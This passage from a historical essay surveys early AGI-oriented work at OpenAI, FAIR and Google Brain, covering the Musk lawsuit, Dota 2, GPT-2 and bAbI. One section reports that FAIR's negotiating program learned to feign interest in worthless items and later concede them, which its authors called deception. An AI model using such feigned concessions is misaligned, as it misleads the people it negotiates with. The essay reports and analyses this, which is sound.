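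In July 2019, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a stake with a capped return. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing, and the two companies would build AI supercomputers on it together. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft also became the preferred partner for commercialising any OpenAI technology short of AGI. Microsoft did not get a seat on the board or a licence to AGI.

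Critics thought the deal contradicted OpenAI's founding promise to be free of financial obligations. Brockman replied that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology, that licensing would pay for building AGI, and that it would refuse any licence that went against the mission. The deal is harder to reconcile with the notice from four months earlier, in which OpenAI described itself as focused exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI.

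### What the founders wrote in private

Musk left the board in February 2018. Six years later he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had turned a charity into a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2024). Much of the evidence is now public, but OpenAI released a good part of it in its own blog posts, where it chose what to include.

The emails support some of the doubts about the 2015 announcement. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk advised them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the non-profit actually received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The announcement warned that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next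 few years, but the commitment was still largely for show.

Sutskever wrote to Musk in 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever added, in a parenthesis that VentureBeat printed but OpenAI omitted when quoting the email in the main text of its post, that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". This is a more practical reason for openness than any in the public announcement. The exchange also weakens Musk's complaint that OpenAI later became secretive behind his back.

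The dispute over money is mostly about events in 2017. OpenAI had found that its game-playing programs needed far more computing than it had expected, and Sutskever wrote in July that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces messages showing that the founders and Musk agreed in the summer of 2017 to look for a for-profit structure. Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit as early as November 2015. He now wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and in September his wealth manager registered a company to be the for-profit. Brockman and Sutskever objected that these terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk broke off the talks, told them to leave or continue as a non-profit, and said he would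 stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

Musk's lawyers quoted notes that Brockman wrote that November, including "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and a remark that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". They argued that the founders were hiding a plan to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It argued that Brockman and Sutskever had considered Musk's demand for a commitment and refused it because accepting would have been dishonest, and that Musk knew they preferred a for-profit.

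The longer notes seriously weaken the claim that Musk wanted OpenAI to remain purely a charity. In a September call, he asked how to move from a non-profit to a for-profit company that was "essentially" philanthropic. But the notes also reflect worse on OpenAI than its commentary suggests. Brockman wrote that if they went ahead, Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. In their September email to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. OpenAI's website around that time described the staff as dedicated to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

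At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control. On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. According to the verdict form, reported by The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said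 he would appeal.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the profit cap by turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose but can pay its shareholders without limit. OpenAI stresses that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. At the conversion the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%. Under the old rules the non-profit would have received all returns above the caps. If AGI proves as valuable as OpenAI expected in 2019, the Foundation has therefore given up most of its claim in exchange for a share that is worth something sooner. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company took a first step towards selling shares to the public in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Altman had published new principles in April 2026, which omit the promise to stop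 competing, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026).

### Gym and Universe

OpenAI's first products were tools for other researchers. Reinforcement-learning groups in 2016 often tested their programs on slightly different versions of the same task, which made their results hard to compare. To address this, Brockman, Vicki Cheung and colleagues introduced *OpenAI Gym* that year, a free collection of tasks that all connect to a learning program in the same way. In CartPole, one of the simplest tasks, the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns one point for every moment the pole stays up. Other tasks included Atari games and simulated walking robots. OpenAI did not present them as a measure of general intelligence. Researchers could switch tasks without rewriting their program, and Gym became the standard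 interface in the field.

OpenAI released Universe in December 2016 as a platform for measuring and training general intelligence on games, websites and other software. A program saw the pixels on a screen and worked a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could use any software that a person could. The first release had about a thousand environments, many of them small browser games. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to learn unfamiliar ones quickly. This aim was more demanding than that of DQN, with which DeepMind had only shown that one method could learn many games separately.

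OpenAI never reported such an agent. Universe ran ordinary software in real time through a remote-desktop connection, so researchers could not speed up a game to gather experience faster, and connection delays added noise. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk about the project on learning new games quickly: "Fundamentally, we're not where we want to be". OpenAI later stopped supporting Universe and pointed its users to Gym Retro, a collection of old console games that run quickly on an emulator.

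OpenAI used Gym Retro to measure how well programs could apply what they had learned to new game levels. In *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), Alex Nichol and colleagues let programs train on 47 levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games and then gave them about 18 hours of play on each of 11 new levels. The best program averaged about 3,100 points. The same learning method scored about 1,500 without practice on the old levels, so the practice helped, but the programs were still far from learning as well as people. Four people who had practised on the training levels for two hours averaged about 7,400 after an hour on each new level. Nichol and colleagues published the test as a benchmark for other researchers.

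### Dota 2

OpenAI's most public test was Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities and can see only the parts of the map near their team's heroes and other friendly units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Sutskever thought self-play in such a setting was a key path to AGI, because the opponents always improve along with the learner.

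OpenAI began with a simplified contest between two players using the same hero. In August 2017, at The International, the game's world championship, its program beat the professional Danil Ishutin, after beating other leading players in private that week. Visitors to the event then defeated it with strange tactics. Sutskever had already told Musk in July that the program could beat OpenAI's best test player but that people could exploit it "by playing weirdly". The program had learned through self-play to beat good opponents who played more or less as it did, and it had seldom played against others.

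For the full game, OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero. The game's software gave them about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of every visible unit, instead of screen images. They chose an action about 7.5 times a second.

The program had to learn that an action can pay off many minutes later. OpenAI did this partly by changing the discount on later rewards. At γ = 0.998 per decision, a reward loses half its value in 346 decisions, or about 46 seconds. As training went on, OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997, which stretches that to about five minutes. The program also had to learn to cooperate, and here OpenAI mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average:

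$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the average over the team, and τ, the "team spirit", runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, for an average of 2. At τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6. At τ = 1, all five receive 2. OpenAI started with a low τ so that each hero could learn which of its own actions were useful, and raised it later.

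OpenAI Five beat a team of commentators and former professionals in early August 2018. Later that month, at The International in Vancouver, it lost to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian professional team, and then to a team of Chinese veterans. OpenAI said the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. In April 2019, after several more months of training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It was the first AI to beat the world champions at a major video game.

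OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, and 29 teams beat it at least once. This was a much better test than two games against OG, because thousands of people had time to look for weaknesses. A few of them found the kind of exploit that had worked in 2017.

All of these matches used a restricted version of the game. OG could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and some items and abilities that create extra units were not allowed. Each team picks five different heroes, so the choice of 17 gives

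$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} = 6{,}188 \times 792 \approx 4.9 \text{ million}$$

line-ups, compared with about 22 quadrillion for all 117. Knowing how heroes combine is a large part of what professionals learn, so the restriction removed much of their advantage. Hand-written rules also made some decisions for OpenAI Five, including which items to buy and in what order.

OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions and attributed them to a shortage of time, not a limit of the method. It had trained the program with up to 25 heroes and reached about the 95th percentile of players, but the program was not learning fast enough to reach professional level before the match. That explanation is fair, but it leaves untested the harder claim that the method could succeed in the unrestricted game. In December 2018 Altman had told Musk that the final tournament would be "on an unrestricted game", after which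 OpenAI would call this kind of reinforcement learning "complete". The tournament went ahead under restrictions, and OpenAI retired the program.

Players also complained that a program reading exact numbers can see the whole visible battlefield at once, as AlphaStar's first version could. OpenAI had lengthened OpenAI Five's reaction time to about a fifth of a second to make the contest fairer, but did not make it work from pixels. The program had also played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota by the time it met OG. Berner and colleagues presented as their main finding that a known learning method kept improving as they gave it more computing power. The result was good evidence for this and supported the argument for raising billions, but it did not show that the program could learn anything else, and OpenAI never tested it on another game.

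### The robot hand and the Rubik's cube

In June 2017 Sutskever promised Musk that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls. OpenAI published *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues) 28 months later, in October 2019, with a video of a human-shaped hand turning the cube's faces with its fingers.

Robots learn slowly in the real world and break, so OpenAI trained its network entirely in simulation. But no simulation matches reality exactly, and a network can come to rely on details the simulation gets wrong, such as how slippery the cube is. OpenAI therefore varied those details automatically. Training began in a single simulated world. When the network did well with the largest cube allowed so far, for example, the software allowed slightly larger ones, and when it did badly, the software narrowed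 the range. The software adjusted friction, gravity and many other properties in the same way. A network that can handle thousands of different simulated worlds is more likely to handle the real one. The network also had a memory, and it appeared to use its first few moves to infer the properties of the cube and hand.

An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, calculated the sequence of turns, and the network learned only how to carry each one out without dropping the cube. This was sensible because computers had been solving Rubik's cubes for decades, while no robot hand of this kind could reliably manipulate one.

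| How the system tracked the cube | Scrambles needing about 15 turns | Hardest scrambles, 26 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras for position, sensors inside the cube for its faces | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from ten attempts, so the 20% that OpenAI reported for the hardest scrambles means two successes. Another ten attempts with the same hand could easily have produced none or four.

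Gary Marcus, who had also questioned DeepMind's account of AlphaZero, objected that "solving" the cube suggested the network had mastered the puzzle, and that press reports had understood it that way. He also thought OpenAI had given too little prominence to the low success rate and to the special cube with sensors inside. OpenAI could answer that its blog post named Kociemba's algorithm and gave both success rates, 60% and 20%, and that it had described its subject as dexterity from the beginning. Both are right, because the details were there but the title made the misunderstanding likely. The strongest part of the result was the hand's robustness. It kept working, if less well, when researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or nudged the cube with a toy giraffe, though its training had included none of these.

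Sutskever predicted in July 2017 that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led it, explained in 2021 that other fields offered far more data to learn from.

### GPT-2

In 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now". By December 2018 Altman hoped that OpenAI could generate short stories within a year, and it did so within two months. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Alec Radford and colleagues presented GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion adjustable weights that used the Transformer, a design from Google. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from eight million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI chose ones that Reddit users had linked to and given at least three votes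 of approval.

Radford and colleagues then gave GPT-2 tasks without training it for them or adjusting its weights. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (for "too long; didn't read") after an article and let the network continue. To get a translation, they showed it a few pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
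|---|---|---|
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 52.7% correct | 19% for earlier language models |
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% correct | 63.7% for the previous best system |
| Answering questions about a text | 55 out of 100 | About 89 for people and for the best specially trained system |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 on the standard BLEU scale | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
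| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that could look up documents |

GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text. It was mostly poor at the tasks people would want done. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues reported these failures plainly and regarded the results as a first sign that a large enough network can pick up tasks from ordinary text. Scores generally rose with the size of the network. GPT-2 was the closest thing to a general system that OpenAI built in the 2010s, since it tried every task in the table with a single set of weights, whereas OpenAI Five and the robot hand each did one thing.

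At first OpenAI released only a small version of the network, in February 2019, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It cited the Charter's warning that it would publish less. Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of stirring up fear and shutting out academics who wanted to study the system. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in a blog post, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, that the research was solid but not a surprising leap, and criticised the way OpenAI had presented it to the press. Others doubted that withholding the full network would achieve much, and in August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and released a copy of similar size with about $50,000 worth of computing.

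OpenAI replied that it was experimenting with a norm the field would need later, when systems became more dangerous. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, working with outside groups in between to look for harm. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the credibility of the full network's news stories 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI's detector recognised the full network's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

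The absence of harm does not settle who was right, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, as critics had suspected, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor, without releasing its weights.

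## Facebook AI Research: learning through language and simple question tasks

Yann LeCun set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in December 2013. He had made his name at Bell Labs with neural networks that read handwritten cheques, and he kept a part-time post at New York University. His announcement, quoted in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013), gave the laboratory the long-term goal of "bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence". This was vaguer than the goals DeepMind and OpenAI stated. Facebook described the goal more fully for the laboratory's fifth anniversary in 2018, writing that the ultimate aim had been to understand intelligence, discover its fundamental principles and make machines significantly more intelligent.

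In interviews LeCun talked mostly about common sense. In Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, he gave the example of people hearing that Yann picked up a bottle and walked out of the room. They know that the bottle left with him, and they also assume that he stood up and opened a door, though nobody mentioned either. LeCun thought that machines would have to acquire this background knowledge as people do, mostly by observation, without labelled examples or rewards. He admitted that nobody knew how to do this, saying "We have lots of ideas, they just don't work that well."

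LeCun also promised openness and said that FAIR published nearly everything it did. He argued that good researchers expect it and that the problem was too big for any one company. He gave the first reason publicly, and it is close to what Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk privately about OpenAI's openness. FAIR largely kept the promise during the 2010s. It released its papers, datasets and much of its code, including PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks that researchers widely adopted after 2017.

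### LeCun's objection to "AGI"

LeCun wanted machines as intelligent as people, but he came to dislike the term "artificial general intelligence". He still used it in April 2017, when he told Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, that the goal was quite far off. By August 2019, in an interview for the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he was arguing that the term is misleading because human intelligence is "nothing like general".

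His argument is partly mathematical. About a million nerve fibres connect the eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off at a given moment, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A yes-or-no judgement about what the eye sees, such as whether there is a face, assigns one of two answers to every pattern, so the number of possible judgements is

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

Three fibres would allow 8 patterns and 256 possible judgements. With a million fibres, a brain of finite size can make only a tiny fraction of the possible judgements. LeCun says people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them.

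The counting is correct, but it has little bearing on AGI as the other laboratories used the term. Almost all of those judgements are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want a machine to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula gives such complicated problems very little weight, and OpenAI's Charter refers only to economically valuable work. LeCun repeated the argument in late 2025 and called general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported. He argued that a person can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

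Much of this dispute is about terminology. Jerome Pesenti, who ran Facebook's AI work from 2018, told Wired in an interview reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019) that the laboratory's objective was "to match human intelligence", but that many people there, including LeCun, thought the concept of AGI didn't mean much. LeCun has since helped to propose a replacement in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI that can learn to outperform people at "anything important that we can do" and can also handle tasks beyond human ability. The paper favours specialisation, but "anything important" brings back most of the breadth that it rejects in AGI, and the AI it describes is close to a very good general method.

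### The bAbI tasks

FAIR's first test of progress towards common sense was a set of very easy questions. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) borrowed their approach from software testing, where programmers check one small function at a time. Each of their twenty bAbI tasks checks one skill, such as counting, handling negation or working out who "he" refers to. The questions are about short stories, which are generated along with the correct answers by a simulated world like that of an old text adventure game. The simulation uses about 150 words and typically has four characters, six places and three objects.

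In one story, John is in the playground, John picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The program is then asked where the football is, a small-scale version of LeCun's bottle example. No single sentence gives the answer, so the program has to combine the first two and ignore the third.

Weston and colleagues' own program was a memory network, which stores each sentence separately and searches the store when it receives a question. To locate the football, it first looks for the sentence that best matches the question and finds that John picked the football up. It then looks for a sentence that fits both the question and that first fact, and finds that John is in the playground. Finally, it ranks the possible one-word answers and chooses "playground". Weston and colleagues compared the memory network with an LSTM, a standard network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running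 summary.

Every program had 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions per task. The pass mark was 95%, which Weston and colleagues called arbitrary.

| Task | LSTM | Original memory network | Extended memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining two facts | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 48% | 47% | 100% |
| Counting | 49% | 68% | 85% |
| Relative positions of shapes | 51% | 54% | 65% |
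| Finding a path | 8% | 0% | 36% |
| Tasks passed, out of 20 | 0 | 7 | 16 |

The failures were informative, as Weston and colleagues had hoped. The original memory network ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "What is north of the bedroom?" from "What is the bedroom north of?" The extended version, which used short runs of words, could. It still failed two tasks, on positions and paths, even with 10,000 training questions, probably because these tasks require a search through many possibilities. The comparison with the LSTM was uneven because the memory networks' training data showed which sentences mattered for each answer, while the LSTM's included only the answers.

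Most of these scores come from networks trained on one task each. Weston and colleagues also trained one extended network on all twenty tasks together. It averaged 92%, against 93% for the separate networks, though it passed only 13 tasks. This single network was a general system within the small world of the tasks, whereas training a separate network for each task shows only that the method is general.

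Other groups improved the scores quickly. By the end of 2016 FAIR's Recurrent Entity Network, which keeps an updated record for each character and object, had passed all twenty tasks. It trained on 10,000 questions per task, ten times as many as in the original test.

Weston and colleagues cautioned that a program that passes every bAbI task "is not necessarily close to full reasoning", though one that fails a task will probably fail on real text that needs the same reasoning. The tasks use so few words and phrasings that a network can do well by learning patterns in the simulator's output. Researchers still use them as a controlled test, and *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) notes that the small vocabulary may limit how far results carry over.

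Public accounts of this work were less careful. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) said the memory network showed what "may be the early stirrings of common sense", based on its answers about a very simplified summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. In the same article, published in August, LeCun said researchers had not yet worked out how to teach neural networks to plan. Three months later, *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research*, by Facebook's chief technology officer (Schroepfer, 2015), listed the ability to train computers to "understand natural language, predict, and plan" among FAIR's achievements.

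Facebook hoped to move beyond toy stories by having a memory network learn from M, an assistant in its Messenger app that relied on human staff for difficult requests. It closed M in January 2018, before software could replace the staff. Gary Marcus had told MIT Technology Review that deep learning might never have enough data to handle language. LeCun was closer to right, but the systems that eventually held good conversations learned by predicting enormous amounts of ordinary text, as GPT-2 did, and bAbI contributed little to them.

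### A kindergarten for machines

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) wanted a machine that could keep learning new tasks through conversation. They proposed educating it in a simulated "kindergarten" before it met real people. The machine, called the Learner, exchanges messages with two simple programs. The Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1, and the Environment carries out commands and describes a small world of walls, water, apples and pears.

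The Learner starts by producing gibberish. It first earns rewards for repeating strings of characters, then for sending the Environment a command such as "I move". Later the Teacher rewards only results, so a correct command earns nothing if a wall blocks the way. When the Teacher asks it to pick up an object, the Learner might at first name every object it knows until one works. Once it has learned the command "look", it can check what is in front of it and name that.

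The Learner is supposed to build new skills on old ones. The Teacher might have it move and look until an apple appears, and then tell it that this is called finding an apple. After several examples of different lengths, the Learner should understand that it has to keep moving and looking until it succeeds. If it can already count, carry things and find its way home, it should need almost no practice to fetch one apple and two bananas.

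Mikolov and colleagues planned a public competition with unfamiliar test tasks, such as trading goods or following a Teacher who speaks a new language. The winner would be the Learner that completed the most new tasks in a fixed time. Slow learning would therefore lower a Learner's score, whereas DeepMind's Atari scores did not penalise DQN for needing 38 days' worth of play.

The roadmap described how the Learner would be taught in much more detail than how it would be built. Mikolov and colleagues admitted that they had no concrete proposal for building it, and *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) criticised the lack of detail on some critical elements. Mikolov and colleagues did insist that the Learner be able to represent any algorithm, since people can do so with pencil and paper. Hassabis later made a similar argument against LeCun, whose own laboratory had produced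 the roadmap. They also thought it premature to discuss whether AI would be "friendly", because machines would need years, if not decades, to compete with people. OpenAI was founded the following month, partly because of that concern.

In *CommAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) turned the plan into free software. They rejected Go and StarCraft as tests of general AI because programs can win with tricks specific to the game, and because newcomers need a lot of computing power and expertise to take part. They thought putting many games on one platform, as OpenAI had done with Universe, would produce only a "ragtag collection" without a clear goal.

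In CommAI the learner receives one bit and sends one bit at each step, and at first receives rewards on a separate channel. Nothing in the set-up identifies letters or words. The simplest tasks, CommAI-mini, use strings of capital letters. The learner might receive the description "AB or CD" and the string ABAB, and should answer "true" because the string contains only the permitted pieces. Or it might receive "description: C; produce." and have to write a string of Cs. At eight bits per character, that instruction is 192 bits long. After a mistake, the software supplies a correct answer in simple English, which the learner must also learn to read.

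Baroni and colleagues conjectured that no existing method could solve these tasks without an astronomical number of examples. The conjecture was plausible, but presenting the tasks as raw bits made them an odd test of how useful a system would be to people. According to the roadmap, the tasks would not be unreasonably hard for a person in the same position, but most people would struggle with a stream of ones and zeros.

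GoodAI, a Prague company founded by the game developer Marek Rosa, came closest to holding the planned competition. In February 2017 it announced a General AI Challenge, with $5 million in prizes over several years, and based the first round on CommAI. Entrants had to write programs that learned a series of small tasks and used the earlier ones to learn later ones faster. The round did not produce the kind of learner the roadmap described. In 2018 GoodAI held a second round, unrelated to CommAI, on how to avoid a dangerous race between AI developers. The contest appears to have lapsed after that.

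### SCAN and the word "jump"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a simpler way to check whether neural networks could combine skills as the roadmap required. Lake had already criticised DQN for not learning the way people do. Both men now worked at FAIR, and Lake also had a post at New York University. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) took CommAI's navigation tasks and removed the bits, the rewards and the Teacher. The result was SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates a command into a list of actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, done four times. SCAN has 20,910 commands, built from thirteen words, and six possible actions.

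Anyone who knows what "jump", "run" and "run twice" mean can work out "jump twice". Lake and Baroni tested whether recurrent networks, the type that then dominated machine translation, could do the same. They tried 180 network designs and held back different commands from training.

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
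| Those combining "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Those combining "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the network was still trained on the command by itself thousands of times. It did well with "turn left" because many other commands in its training also included a left turn. The jump action appeared in training only by itself. The network's representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other, so the network had not learned that jumping is the same kind of action as running.

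After training on eight longer commands with "jump", the best network still handled only 38.3% of the others, and after 32 it handled 88.4%. Lake and Baroni saw a similar weakness in a small English-to-French translator. It learned to translate "I am daxy", which contains an invented adjective, from 1,000 repetitions, but it correctly translated only one of eight variations such as "you are daxy".

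Lake and Baroni considered whether the result showed only that networks do badly when the test differs from the training data. They answered that the training commands contained all the information needed, since they showed how "twice" works with every other verb. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. But a follow-up by Lake, Baroni and João Loula, described in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), tested networks on new combinations of words they already knew from many other commands, and the networks still did not combine them systematically.

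The result was awkward for FAIR, which relied on neural networks and had named recombining skills as a requirement for general AI. It was also strong evidence, because SCAN is much easier than CommAI. However, it applied only to the networks of the time. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported substantially better results from a network that processed word order separately from word meaning. In 2017 Lake and Baroni had suggested training networks on many related sets of rules so that the networks would learn how to learn new ones. In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that this approach gave a standard type of network a humanlike ability to combine new words.

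### The negotiating agents

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), FAIR's best-known language experiment, trained programs to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

The program first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, after which it was fluent but compromised too readily. It then practised by negotiating with a copy of itself, with the points it earned as the reward. Lewis and colleagues also let it plan ahead. Before each message, it drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest expected score.

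With both improvements, the program averaged 4.6 points against people, who averaged 4.2, but the version that only imitated people had averaged 4.7. The improved program bargained so stubbornly that people often chose to get nothing rather than give in, and only 57% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the imitator. It sometimes asked for items that were worthless to it and later gave them up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues called this learning to deceive, though a program can arrive at the tactic by choosing messages that lead to good scores, without modelling what its partner believes.

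In July 2017 newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two AI programs because they had invented their own language. The programs had produced repetitive strings of English words that made little sense to people. Lewis and colleagues had already explained the cause in their paper, published in June. If both copies of the program learned at the same time, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one copy fixed and regularly interrupted the practice with more training on human conversations.

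The two learning programs drifted from good English because their reward depended only on points, not on the language they used. The researchers wanted programs that could talk to people, so they changed the training. There was no emergency, and the programs in the paper are the ones that resulted from this change. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers change the settings of experiments all the time.

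### Meta's change of goal

Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, release it openly where responsible, and make it widely available. In April, LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was still saying that "there is no such thing as AGI", according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024). He also thought that large language models, the successors of GPT-2, would never reach human-level intelligence, although Meta was spending heavily on them. He wanted systems that learn how the physical world works from sources such as video, much as he had in 2015.

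In June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put Alexandr Wang in charge, whose data company, Scale AI, had just received about $14 billion from Meta. The following month Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. This weakened the commitment to openness that LeCun had used to recruit his researchers.

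In a 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that Meta preferred to call its goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence". That November, he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company. The company, AMI Labs, takes its name from that term.

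## Google Brain: large neural networks without a declared AGI goal

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it already had a neural-network group, Google Brain. The group began in early 2011, when Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, ran into Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was consulting for the company. Ng told him about a small experiment at X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. Dean gave it a fifth of his working time, and Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience, soon joined them. Five years later, the group had about a hundred members, according to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016).

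Google Brain first published a mission in about 2016. *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017) gives it as "Make machines intelligent. Improve people's lives." Google explained on the group's web page that this meant building "highly flexible models" that learn their own features, and pointed to uses in Search, Translate and Photos. Researchers chose their own topics and decided how closely to work with product teams. The mission did not mention AGI or set a level of intelligence to reach.

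People around the group did think about AGI, however. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Lewis-Kraus that AGI was the ultimate goal, well beyond the AI in the company's products. Members of Brain believed that a machine that could translate fluently would be on its way to becoming a generally intelligent personal assistant.

### Ng's single algorithm

Ng had a more theoretical reason to expect generality. The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013) quotes him on the older view, which he associated with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence comes from thousands of simple agents working together. On that view, engineers would have to build one module for language, another for speech and so on. Ng was drawn to the opposite idea, that the brain uses a single learning algorithm for nearly everything. (The experiment at X was nevertheless called Project Marvin, after Minsky.)

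The evidence comes from animal experiments in which neuroscientists rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part learned to process images. Ng hypothesised that if the same tissue can learn either job, programmers might need to find only one learning procedure, or a handful. The experiments show that brain tissue is flexible, but they are far from showing that one procedure accounts for language, planning and everything else people do.

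Dean's interest in generality was more practical. Google was designing a chip to run neural networks faster, and he told Lewis-Kraus that special-purpose hardware is normally a bad idea because it speeds up only one thing. He said this chip was worth building "because of the generality of neural networks", which meant it would help with speech, pictures and text.

### The cat experiment

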